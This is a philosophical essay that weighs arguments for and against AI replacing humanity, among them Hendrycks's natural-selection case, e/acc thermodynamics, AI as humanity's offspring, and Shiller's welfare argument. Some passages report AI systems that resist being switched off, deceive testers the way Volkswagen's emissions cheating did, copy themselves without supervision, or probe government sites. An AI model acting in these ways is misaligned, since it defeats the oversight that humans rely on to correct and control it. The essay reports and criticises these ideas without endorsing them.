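### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Like Sutton, Hendrycks expects AI to surpass people in every domain while competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back. But he is appalled by this future, and he thinks the AI systems that spread will be the selfish ones.

Natural selection doesn't require genes or living things. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for it, and Hendrycks argues that AI will meet them all:

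- **Variation.** AI systems will differ in their goals, abilities and limits, because companies, armies and individuals will want different things from them.
- **Retention.** New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers will copy, modify or imitate what already works.
- **Differential fitness.** Some designs will spread faster than others.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematical basis for this, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

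w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Here z measures the trait, such as willingness to break rules, in each system, and w is the number of successors that system leaves. The bars mark averages. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term covers changes during copying, such as a developer editing the trait.

Hendrycks's main example is a company that tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". The looser rule gives the AI more options, so an AI that follows it will sometimes do better. Suppose half of all systems follow each rule, and those with the looser rule leave 10 percent more successors per generation. If every successor inherits its rule unchanged, the looser rule's share rises to about 72 percent after ten generations and 99 percent after fifty. AI might go through that many generations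 very quickly, while animals would take decades or centuries.

Other traits could spread in the same way. Owners will tend to keep a system that is difficult to switch off. A system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information to the detriment of others, whether or not the system intends it. One careful developer can't solve the problem, because systems from less careful developers will outcompete its own.

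The weak point is the assumed sign of the covariance. The equation would hold equally well if obedient systems left more successors, and then obedience would spread. Boudry and Friederich make this objection using the example of domestic animals. Breeders selected many dogs for meekness and killed the ones that attacked people. All three of Lewontin's conditions held, yet selection produced the opposite of selfishness. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to develop and release, as they did when GPT-5 followed GPT-4.

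This is a strong reply, but it doesn't show that AI will be safe. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that people breed some dogs to fight, and that an army could breed AI to kill. The breeders are also rival companies and governments, not humanity as a whole, and their customers may want a system that bends the rules.

Selfish AIs could also deceive the developers who test them. Hendrycks cites Volkswagen, which built cars that ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted on the road. If developers discard every AI that behaves selfishly in testing, they keep the unselfish ones and also those that hide their selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system must be selfish before it has a reason to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is true, but a flaw in training could produce the first selfish systems, and testing could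 then favour the ones that hide their selfishness best.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI "went feral" and began copying itself without human supervision. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, all three want complete central human control over AI reproduction, and Szathmáry warns that AI could otherwise "replace or at least dominate humans". Boudry thinks the feral scenario is further off than they suggest.

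If the biologists are right, Sutton's advice would be dangerous, because he wants to avoid central control and they think central control of reproduction keeps selection from working against people. Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is fixed either. He asks companies and governments to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure, and believes people could "thwart Darwinian logic" that way.

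### Whether the only choice is when

Three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, are much less hopeful about cooperation and much happier about the result. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that AI will inevitably replace all human labour, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way.

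They predict the end of human jobs, not the end of humans. But in Critch's and Kulveit's accounts, dependence on human labour protects people, and full automation would remove that dependence, so this prediction matters for replacement too.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that physical limits and economic incentives determine which technologies appear, and roughly in what order. Their evidence is that people working separately keep inventing the same things. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's and Elisha Gray's lawyers filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found an empire with irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army, although its society had developed separately from Europe's for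 more than 10,000 years.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that societies often leave useful inventions unused. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. He also argues that modern AI owes a lot to particular decisions. Google published the research behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, and donors funded OpenAI's founding without expecting a return.

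The simultaneous inventions show that one inventor can't stop a technology by refusing to work on it. If Bell had given up, Gray would still have had the telephone. They don't show what would have happened if every government had banned telephones. Drago's example of the wheel doesn't prove much about AI either, because the societies that did without wheels had no neighbours with carts, while countries considering whether to give up advanced AI would watch one another closely.

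Barnett and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Fortune reported that Besiroglu was leaving Epoch AI, the nonprofit research group he co-founded, for Mechanize, and that Barnett and Erdil would join him there. The essay ends with an invitation to software engineers to apply for jobs, which means that Mechanize expects its employees to change when automation arrives. Drago goes further and says that anyone who truly believed automation was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit, but a person can believe something is coming and want it sooner.

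### What past restraint shows

Barnett and colleagues discuss several attempts to restrain technology:

| Technology | What governments did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Printing, 15th and 16th centuries | Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers | Protestantism grew anyway |
| Industrial machinery, early 19th century | Britain banned exports | Smugglers took the designs abroad |
| Strong encryption, 1990s | The United States classified it as a munition and sought government access | The effort collapsed within five years |
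| Nuclear weapons | Governments tried to limit their spread | Many countries still built and stockpiled them |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Regulators restricted it heavily | It nearly ended |
| Human cloning | Countries around the world stopped it | The restraint has lasted about a generation |

They think restraining a technology works when a substitute does the job nearly as well, as coal and gas did for nuclear power, or when the benefits take a long time to arrive. A cloned child, for example, would need decades to give any country an advantage. Restraint fails when a technology quickly gives its users an overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide, as they expect advanced AI to do.

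The pattern is sensible, but people can sometimes create the substitute. Renewable energy was once too expensive to compete with coal, but governments and investors who wanted something cleaner supported it for years until it could. Drago calls this differential technological development, deliberately speeding up the safer technology. He wants the same support for AI that helps people do their jobs, and argues that it has to come soon, because customers who have lost their wages won't be able to buy that AI.

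Drago also objects that the theory can't be proven wrong, since its defenders can say that any technology people gave up must not have been very useful. That would be a serious fault if they judged a technology's usefulness only after people gave it up. But most people on both sides already expect AI to have very large economic and military benefits, so the theory clearly predicts that outright bans on it will fail.

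Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to interpret. Many countries built them, but Hendrycks notes that cooperation against their spread stopped several others from doing so. This is a success if the goal is to keep disasters rare. The same degree of success may not be enough for superintelligence, because the world has survived several nuclear powers but might not survive even one uncontrollable AI.

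However, the rule about overwhelming advantages applies only if the advantage goes to the people who adopt the technology. A bomb makes the country that owns it more powerful, but an AI that escapes its builders' control makes them less powerful, so a government that understood the danger would have a selfish reason not to build one.

Governments might use AI weapons despite the risk of losing control of them. Hendrycks imagines leaders in a war who see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they use the weapons and a 100 percent chance of defeat if they don't. Gradual replacement is even harder to stop, because each company that automates another department gains from it.

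Events in 2026 suggest that AI companies can slow down, at least briefly. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. The same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic head Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to accept evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

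It is harder for AI companies to agree on a common pace than for one company to pause on its own. OpenAI stopped only its own work, after its agents misbehaved, and planned to resume. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump that month is voluntary.

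This is fairly good evidence against the idea that competition makes any delay impossible, but much weaker evidence that people could permanently give up superintelligence. A company loses some time if it stops for a few weeks to repair its safeguards, but to give up superintelligence for good, it must trust every rival to do the same. The pauses are consistent with the position of Barnett and colleagues, who allow that delay and regulation may be possible.

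### If replacement were inevitable anyway

Even if Sutton is right that succession will come sooner or later, it doesn't follow that succession is good. Everyone dies, but it still matters a great deal whether a person dies at nine or at ninety, and whether someone killed them.

Sutton sometimes seems to treat inevitability as a reason for approval. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he suggests viewing AI as the "inevitable next big step" in the development of the universe, in which case people should embrace it with courage and pride. Inevitability might be a reason to prepare for something, such as a flood, or to make peace with it, but it isn't a reason to be proud of it. Sutton also gives Patel other reasons to feel positive, including a comparison of AI with humanity's offspring, but those need their own defence.

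Hendrycks accuses Sutton, Page and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber of confusing evolution with progress. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar that now makes many of them ill, and a tendency to favour kin, which feeds racism. Evolution might be no better for digital minds. If they competed without limit, those that cared about beauty, pleasure or friendship could lose to those that cared only about spreading. The survivors might spend their existence in an arms race that benefited none of them. This is a problem even for someone who doesn't mind losing humanity, because the digital minds that replaced it could be miserable.

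Sutton told Patel that he was open to change because humanity's record is poor, and that most people already have little influence over who controls governments or atomic bombs. Patel replied that a Russian in the early 1900s could have agreed that the tsar was doing a bad job and that the country needed change, but would still have been wise to ask what kind of change before supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go the way one wants.

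But a laboratory that builds superintelligence also imposes a future on everyone else, and arguably a more drastic one. Sutton says that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people" and calls this very important. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession can't be stopped, because people can volunteer for a change only if they can also refuse it. If nobody can refuse succession as a whole, the most he can ask is that people be free to refuse particular parts of it, such as enhancing their own brains.

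Even if the outcome were inevitable, its timing would still be open, and the timing matters. Barnett and colleagues want full automation soon because it could bring medical cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people now living. For somebody who is seriously ill, a ten-year delay could be fatal. But if AI is likely to kill everyone, the same delay would give everyone ten more years of life and allow more time to make the machines safe. Hendrycks argues that even people who care mainly about spreading intelligence through the universe shouldn't hurry. He reckons they would lose at most a few galaxies for each year of delay, which is negligible compared with the risk of ruining the whole future by rushing.

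People could also still influence what kind of succession it is. Sutton's conclusion covers both enhanced humans who keep the vote and machines that ignore everyone, so accepting it is no reason to stop caring which one happens. Laws could forbid AI systems to copy themselves without human approval, or keep them out of armies and power stations until people had some reason to trust them. Even if such laws eventually failed, systems that people had selected for decades for honesty and gentleness would probably make better successors than systems that emerged from unsupervised competition.

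## Whether AI is humanity's child or the next step in evolution

People who welcome succession often give two reasons for it without distinguishing them. One is that digital minds will be humanity's children, and parents should be glad when their children go further than they did. The other is that the universe has long been heading towards greater complexity or intelligence, and digital minds are the next stage. Either could be true without the other. For example, a digital mind that arose on a distant planet might be a new stage of cosmic evolution, but people on Earth would have no reason to feel like its parents.

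The roboticist Hans Moravec made both arguments in *Mind Children* (1988). In passages reproduced in *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he observes that people inherit culture as well as genes, and that they increasingly store that culture outside their bodies, in libraries and computers. For now, culture depends on living people. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it could pass from one generation of machines to the next without people. Moravec calls this a "genetic takeover" and says that human DNA will then no longer be needed.

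He also describes a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". "Usurped" is an odd word for something he looks forward to, since it implies that the progeny take over without waiting for their parents to die or hand over control.

### Digital minds as children

The argument from descent runs roughly like this:

1. Digital minds will be humanity's children, because people will make them and pass on knowledge and culture to them.
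2. Good parents want their children to surpass them, and accept that the children will one day take their place.
3. So humanity should accept digital minds taking its place.

Sutton, who considers succession inevitable, also questions whether we should want control over AI. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes David A. Price's October 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal, in which Sutton compares AI systems to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off. Most parents would be horrified by such a button, so if AI systems are our children, perhaps we shouldn't want one for them either.

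Comparing AI to a child has some merit. A digital mind that learned from human writing would know our languages, quarrels and jokes, and might be the only thing in the universe besides us that did. It would share none of our DNA, but parents also love adopted children who didn't inherit their genes.

The phrase "take their place" means something different for AI than it does for children. Children take their parents' place in a family because the parents grow old and die, which would happen whether or not they had children. Humanity has no such natural lifespan. It renews itself by having children and could go on doing so for a very long time, so machines that ended this renewal would be cutting humanity's existence short. Children also don't normally displace their parents by force, and parents who hope their children will succeed them have not agreed to be killed.

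According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton asked in a 2015 talk what would follow if "everything fails" and AI killed everyone, and whether it would be so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. But one can happily accept that humans won't be the final form and still think it would be terrible for AI to kill them.

Children also share their parents' nature. They feel hunger, pain and affection without being taught, so parents have a fair idea of what sort of creature they are raising. AI developers have to produce anything like affection deliberately, and then find out whether they succeeded. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec called intelligent machines "children of our minds" and expected them to pick up our values along with our skills. But getting machines to share our values is the hard part, and calling them children doesn't help developers do it.

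Sutton's preference for machines that don't learn mainly from human writing makes this problem worse. Such machines might be more capable, but they would inherit less from us than the chatbots that impress him less, so the chatbots have a better claim to be humanity's children.

A child takes nearly two decades to grow up, among peers who will be about as strong and clever as she is. If she turns out cruel, they can restrain her, so her parents can give her independence without endangering everyone. A digital mind might have no comparable childhood. Its makers could run thousands of copies at once, and it might be much more capable than anyone who needed to stop it.

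This also answers much of the argument about the off button. Parents of small children lock doors and hide the scissors, and courts can send grown children to prison. People can do without an off button for their children partly because these other controls usually work, and partly because pressing it would kill someone. If operators keep a copy of a digital mind, they can switch it off and restart it later, which is closer to anaesthetising a person than to killing one. Sutton's point is stronger against permanently deleting a digital mind, if that mind turns out to be a moral patient.

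Perhaps the biggest problem with calling AI humanity's child is that humanity already has children. Anyone who appeals to parental feeling should explain why it is a reason to favour machines over the children who would otherwise inherit the Earth. Most of those children's parents never asked for the digital heir that a few companies are building on everyone's behalf.

Some people in the AI industry seem to think that digital heirs will make biological children unnecessary. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports a Silicon Valley dinner whose host told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. They could upload their minds instead. This is a researcher's paraphrase of one host's remarks, so it is weak evidence of how common the idea is. The idea also confuses uploading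 with reproduction, since an upload would at best be the same person and not a new one.

### Moravec's retirement plan

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec imagined a "long, comfortable retirement" for the whole human race. Fully automated companies would pay taxes, which governments would distribute as pensions, and the retirement age would fall gradually until it reached birth. He did not propose to raise the robots as people raise children. They would not vote, and he saw little reason for qualms about keeping even very superior machines in bondage, because engineers could design them to enjoy it.

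He wanted stronger controls than an off button. Engineers would build something like the whole body of corporate law into each automated company's software, and those laws would require other companies to suppress any that went wrong. This is more cautious than Sutton's position, but few parents would control a child this way.

In Moravec's scenario, people who wanted to turn themselves into robots beyond certain limits would have to give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth. These former humans and the automated companies would be free to redesign themselves as they liked only in space, far from human voters, and the companies' built-in laws would gradually matter less there. Moravec calls both groups "Exes".

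The retirement would then depend on how the Exes behaved. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected most of them to remain decent, because beings that live for a very long time need a good reputation to find partners. But he also expected any that fell behind their neighbours to be eaten, with other Exes reusing their materials, energy and useful thoughts. He added that this might be routine for humans who stayed on Earth too long before joining the Exes. The comparison with inheritance therefore fails, because the heirs might eat some of the people they inherit from.

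### Sutton on human survival

Sutton answers worries about extinction by separating humanity from human bodies. He told Jacobin that biological extinction is "not the point", because the light of humanity, including its understanding and consciousness, "can go on without meat humans". In the Wall Street Journal essay that Slashdot quotes, he says he sees nothing sacred about human DNA.

The remark about DNA addresses a view that few people hold. Most people who oppose human extinction care about the people who would die or the future lives that would be lost, and they would feel the same if human genes were made of some other molecule.

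His comments to Jacobin are more interesting because he names things worth preserving. His argument works only if digital minds are conscious, which nobody has established. It also no longer depends on digital minds being our children. If the goal is for understanding and consciousness to continue, humans or minds from another planet would meet it just as well.

### The universe as a reason

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber puts the cosmic argument in terms of complexity. On his view AI belongs to a movement of the whole universe towards greater complexity, in which humanity is one stage. The argument needs more than a trend, however:

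1. The universe tends towards more complex or more intelligent systems.
2. Digital minds would take this tendency further than humans can.
3. People ought to help the universe go where it tends to go.
4. So people ought to help digital minds take over.

Galaxies, cells and cities have all appeared since the universe began, but this trend towards complexity may not be permanent. Physicists expect the universe eventually to run out of usable energy, after which nothing complex could last. Complexity is also a poor measure of worth. Tax codes, for example, tend to become more complex, but few people regard that as the purpose of government.

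Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a more technical version of this view. Its best-known founder used the name Beff Jezos online, and the podcast Bankless identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI company Extropic. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he introduced the movement in a May 2022 tweet. That July, he and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, set out its doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Some investors and executives have since endorsed e/acc.

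According to the doctrine, matter rearranges itself to capture energy from its surroundings, and this process produced the first living things. Evolution is one case of it, and intelligence is a faster version because it lets an organism notice patterns that lead to resources. In this account, companies and states are larger organisms made of people, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whichever of them are useful. Jezos and bayeslord want to accelerate the whole process and follow what they call the "will of the universe".

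Supporters of e/acc say the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't mind whether minds run on cells or chips. Verdon goes further than some others in the movement. He considers himself a post-humanist and thinks consciousness and intelligence must move to non-biological hardware to spread to the stars.

They also use evolutionary theory to argue against regulation. In their version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within it. They conclude that a market full of competing experiments will adapt better than one under central control. But fitness here means success at reproducing, and parasites can adapt very quickly by that measure. If AI systems that break rules leave more successors, as in Hendrycks's example, then more variety lets rule-breaking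 spread faster.

### What the physics shows

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who calls his idea "dissipative adaptation". A system dissipates energy when it turns useful energy, such as sunlight, into heat. England builds on a 1999 relation by the physicist Gavin Crooks that compares the chance of a process with that of the same process running backwards.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, explains it with billiards. On a table without friction, a film of the moving balls would look just as plausible in reverse. On a real table, friction turns some of the motion into heat in the cloth. For the balls to retrace their paths, the atoms in the cloth would have to return that heat at exactly the right moments, which is absurdly unlikely. The relation says how unlikely:

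P(reverse) / P(forward) = e^(−ΔS)

Here ΔS is the entropy the process adds to its surroundings. In suitable units, it equals the heat the process releases divided by the temperature. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless for work. The more entropy a process produces, the harder it is to reverse.

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, extend this to a comparison between two possible outcomes. They consider a system that receives energy from outside, such as a pool of chemicals in sunlight, and ask which of two states it is more likely to reach. Four things matter:

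- **Number of arrangements.** An outcome is more likely if more arrangements of the atoms count as that outcome.
- **Ease of reversal.** An outcome is more likely if the system could easily go back from it, because the same barriers usually stand in the way in both directions.
- **Average dissipation.** An outcome is more likely if the system releases more heat on the way to it.
- **Consistency.** An outcome is more likely if the amount of heat varies little from one path to another.

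All else being equal, the probability of an outcome rises exponentially with the heat released. Jezos and bayeslord seem to mean this when they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures that turn more energy into entropy.

But other things are seldom equal. Suppose one process always produces 10 units of entropy and another always produces 20. By Crooks's relation, the first is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards, and the second about 485 million times. Yet the first could happen half the time and the second only once in a hundred tries, if the reverse of the second has a chance of about 2 in 100 billion. The process that dissipates twice as much would then be fifty times less likely. A path that absorbs more work is more likely than its own reverse, but not necessarily more likely than a different path from the same starting point. *Thermodynamics and the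 Origin of Life* (2022) raises the same difficulty and describes dissipative adaptation as still somewhat controversial.

The Earth is a good test because it receives energy from the Sun and gives off heat into space. The LessWrong post points out that the Earth would turn sunlight into heat whether or not anything lived on it, since bare soil does this about as well as a tree. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly the same total amount of solar energy as the Earth, yet nothing lives there. Whether life appears depends on chemistry and temperature, and the equation helps little until someone has studied those in detail.

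England's theory supports e/acc even less when applied to the universe as a whole. The theory covers systems that get energy from an outside source, and as far as anyone knows, the universe has no such source. The theory therefore doesn't predict where the universe is going.

If producing entropy were the goal, life would also be a poor way to pursue it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* estimates that supermassive black holes contain about 10^25 times as much entropy as all the stars. Throwing nutrients into any realistic black hole left by a star would produce more entropy than letting bacteria grow on those nutrients.

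Verdon could reply that he wants intelligence to grow and regards entropy as a by-product. But Jezos and bayeslord sometimes write about turning energy into entropy and sometimes about turning it into "utility". These are different goals, and the physics is relevant only to the first.

This physics also doesn't favour chips over cells, or conscious minds over unconscious ones. Jezos and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning intelligence without experience, because it would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. But England's equation has no term for consciousness. A commenter quoted in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Verdon against the charge that he doesn't care about consciousness. The defence seems fair, because Verdon expects consciousness to come with enough intelligence. If he is wrong, his programme could fill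 the galaxy with machines that feel nothing.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics had come out as Verdon hoped, and the universe did tend towards digital minds, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help. The philosopher David Hume complained in the 18th century that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The cosmic argument has the same gap between what the universe tends to do and what people ought to help it do.

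People have been right to resist many natural processes. For most of history, a large share of infants died of natural causes, and nobody now thinks that parents should have helped this happen. A reader who commented on the e/acc notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that it is the will of the universe for the nutrients in her body to return to the soil. The doctor might be right about where the nutrients go, but would still be wrong to refuse treatment.

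Some defenders of e/acc answer that resisting the universe is pointless because you will lose. This advice is hard to understand, because if the tendency towards digital minds is that strong, it will prevail without a movement to support it, and if people can resist it, they need some reason not to.

Jezos and bayeslord give one reason that doesn't depend on thermodynamics. They write that if every species had been scared of "evolutionary forks from itself", human intelligence and civilisation would never have emerged. That may be true, and we can be glad that our ancestors didn't prevent us from existing. But everyone alive also owes their existence to wars and famines that led particular people to meet, and that doesn't justify causing more of them. A fork also has two branches, so the word describes a future in which digital minds flourish alongside humans rather than one in which they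 replace us.

Someone could repair the cosmic argument by adding that conscious intelligence is good, that more of it is better, and that digital minds are the best way to get more. This is a serious position, but it rests on a claim about what is good rather than on the universe's tendencies. That claim would be just as true or false if the universe tended towards something else.

### A loss with something left over

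These objections do not refute the more modest claim that humanity's replacement by digital minds would be a smaller loss if those minds carried on human culture, knowledge and memory than if nothing did.

This claim can be true even if digital minds aren't our children and the universe has no direction, and it is consistent with saying that killing people is wrong. Moravec comes close to it when he regrets that people's genes usually outlast them while much of what they learned dies with them. A dying scientist may take comfort in knowing that her students will continue her work. That comfort is real, even though she would still rather live and would be right to.

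How much comfort humanity could take depends on what the digital minds would keep. Moravec imagined that they would keep almost everything. In an extract from his book in progress, printed with Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, an expanding region of computers stores the old universe in memory as it consumes it, including ancient spacecraft and entire alien biospheres. The inhabitants might go on living as simulations without noticing the change. If those simulations were conscious and were still the same individuals, they would lose very little except the chance to choose whether this happened. If they were only records, nothing would survive of the inhabitants except information about them.

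Much of culture exists only when people practice it. A digital mind could know every recipe ever written without ever having been hungry, and it might have no reason to keep them. Moravec expected the Exes to keep long-established habits because even they couldn't foresee all the consequences of changing them. That reasoning applies much more to honesty and contract law than to lullabies.

How humanity ends also matters. If people gradually had fewer children, taught digital minds what they knew and died of old age, those minds might remember them much as a family remembers its grandparents. If the machines killed everyone, the victims would be remembered by their killers, and each would still have lost the rest of their life, however well they were remembered.

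Cultural continuity is a reason to prefer replacement by minds that remember us over an extinction that leaves nobody, but not over survival, because humans can carry on their culture themselves. People who want human culture to outlast the species could build archives, and perhaps digital minds to look after them, while humans are still here.

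## Whether happier or more numerous digital minds would justify replacing humans

Some philosophers defend replacement because they think what matters is how well lives go, whether those lives are biological or digital. They do not claim that digital minds are our children or that the universe favours them. If digital minds could be much happier than people, or far more numerous, giving them the resources people now use might create much more well-being. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues on these grounds that once such creatures are possible, humanity should bring about its own extinction to make room for them.

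### Shiller's argument

Shiller relies on two assumptions about technology, a principle about future generations, and two claims about costs:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the traits that make human lives go badly.
3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
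4. Resources are finite, and artificial creatures would get more well-being out of them than humans do.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort.
6. So once people can design artificial creatures with significantly better lives, they should let humanity go extinct and leave its resources to those creatures.

Shiller takes machine consciousness for granted, though he admits this is probably his most controversial assumption. He is optimistic about leaving bad traits out of digital minds because he thinks those traits belong to our species, not to intelligence itself. Evolution shaped our bodies for survival and reproduction rather than enjoyment, so we decline with age, want things we can't have, and are often cruel. He may be right that these faults aren't inevitable, but they could still be hard to avoid, just as human values are hard to instil.

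Shiller's moral argument depends mostly on the principle about future generations. Shiller defends it by appealing to the more familiar idea that people shouldn't make themselves slightly better off by making future generations much worse off. If a country keeps burning coal, this will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living there in two hundred years will be different individuals from those who would have lived there otherwise. None of them can complain that burning coal made their own life worse, because without it they wouldn't exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

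Most people still think that burning the coal is wrong. Shiller infers that it is wrong because it means choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, we have as much reason to improve the future as to avoid damaging it. He adds that nearly every large policy has both good and bad effects on distant generations, so if only the bad effects counted, morality would forbid almost all of them.

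But we can explain what is wrong with the coal in another way. Perhaps we owe whoever comes after us a decent chance at a good life, but not the best life any creature could have. Someone who believed this could condemn wrecking the climate without accepting a duty to replace reasonably contented human descendants with blissful machines. Shiller could call it arbitrary to stop at "decent", but most people already stop there when they judge parents, whom they would blame for neglecting a child but not for having an ordinary one.

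Shiller's conclusion is milder than the word "extinction" suggests. He rules out forcing living people and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. He imagines each generation being much smaller than the one before, until the last humans live out their lives with one another and their artificial progeny. He wouldn't stop anyone from having children. He allows that a humanity that refused to replace itself might do nothing wrong, and says only that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" to do.

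Shiller considers the objection that flawless lives would be shallow. He replies that designers could include whatever flaws make a life better, even repeated failure in love, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by luck. He adds that nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will appreciate being solvent later. He also considers the objection that we could improve humans instead, and replies that human bodies aren't easy to fix and that even perfected humans would need food, farmland and space.

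The remaining objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world. Shiller thinks artificial creatures could vary much more than we do, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities anyway. This concession matters because humanity would not be extinct if those communities survived.

He also says that readers may find the conclusion unacceptable and treat the argument as a *reductio*, which shows that at least one of its assumptions is false. They could deny that people can create artificial minds or ever know that they have done so, insist that something about humans is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe future generations little. Another option is to accept that digital minds would live better lives but ask why they need our resources as well as their own.

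### More well-being from the same resources

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) makes a much more detailed case that digital minds could use resources better. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might build "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into their own well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined something similar in 1974, a "utility monster" that gains more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce as much well-being as possible.

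"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources. Some work by reducing the resources each life needs. A digital mind needs no house or medicine, and anyone with spare hardware can copy it. In one hypothetical case from the paper, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That would be 120 times as much life for the same energy, even if each mind was no happier than a person.

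Digital minds might also be happier than humans can be. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Designers wouldn't have to copy this imbalance. They could also remove boredom, which makes most human pleasures fade with repetition.

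Other ways that digital minds could be better off than humans depend on what well-being is. If it consists in getting what one wants, a mind that wanted only for at least fourteen stars to exist would be doing very well. Many readers will take this as a problem for the theory. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a digital mind could instead want friendship, knowledge and achievement, and find them easily in virtual reality. They also discuss minds of very different sizes, since it would be a coincidence if a brain exactly the size of ours were the most efficient at producing well-being.

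Running digital minds faster doesn't produce much more life in total from a given amount of hardware. A fast enough mind might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year, but running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of technology. The same hardware could run two minds at the original speed, so extra speed mostly gives one individual more life.

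*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* raises a problem with the copying route. A billion cheap copies, each about as happy as a person, might together outweigh humanity even though none is a super-beneficiary, an individual who gets more from resources than any human. Whether that distinction matters depends on whether many small claims can together outweigh a large one. For example, a doctor who could either save one life or cure any number of mild headaches would normally save the life.

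Even if super-beneficiaries are possible, nobody knows whether companies would build them. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a worse outcome, in which digital workers earn only what it costs to run them, as in Hanson's emulation economy, and owners constantly erase old minds to make room for more productive ones. Barnett of Mechanize wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that there is no significant evidence yet on whether an AI civilisation would be more or less valuable than a human one in utilitarian terms. This uncertainty is a reason not to replace humans deliberately.

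### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on assumptions. Suppose humans have a total welfare of H = 8 and use a share s = 0.1 of all resources. Digital minds would have a total welfare of D if they were conscious and used all resources. The probability that they are conscious is p, and if they aren't, they have no welfare. Assume also that their welfare is proportional to the resources they use.

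| World | Expected welfare | If D = 80 and p = 0.5 | If D = 800 and p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, no digital minds | H | 8 | 8 |
| Coexistence | H + p(1 − s)D | 44 | 368 |
| Replacement | pD | 40 | 400 |

Replacement beats a world without digital minds whenever pD is greater than H. With D = 80, this holds whenever p is above 0.1. If these were the only two options, someone could be 85 percent sure that digital minds feel nothing and still favour replacement.

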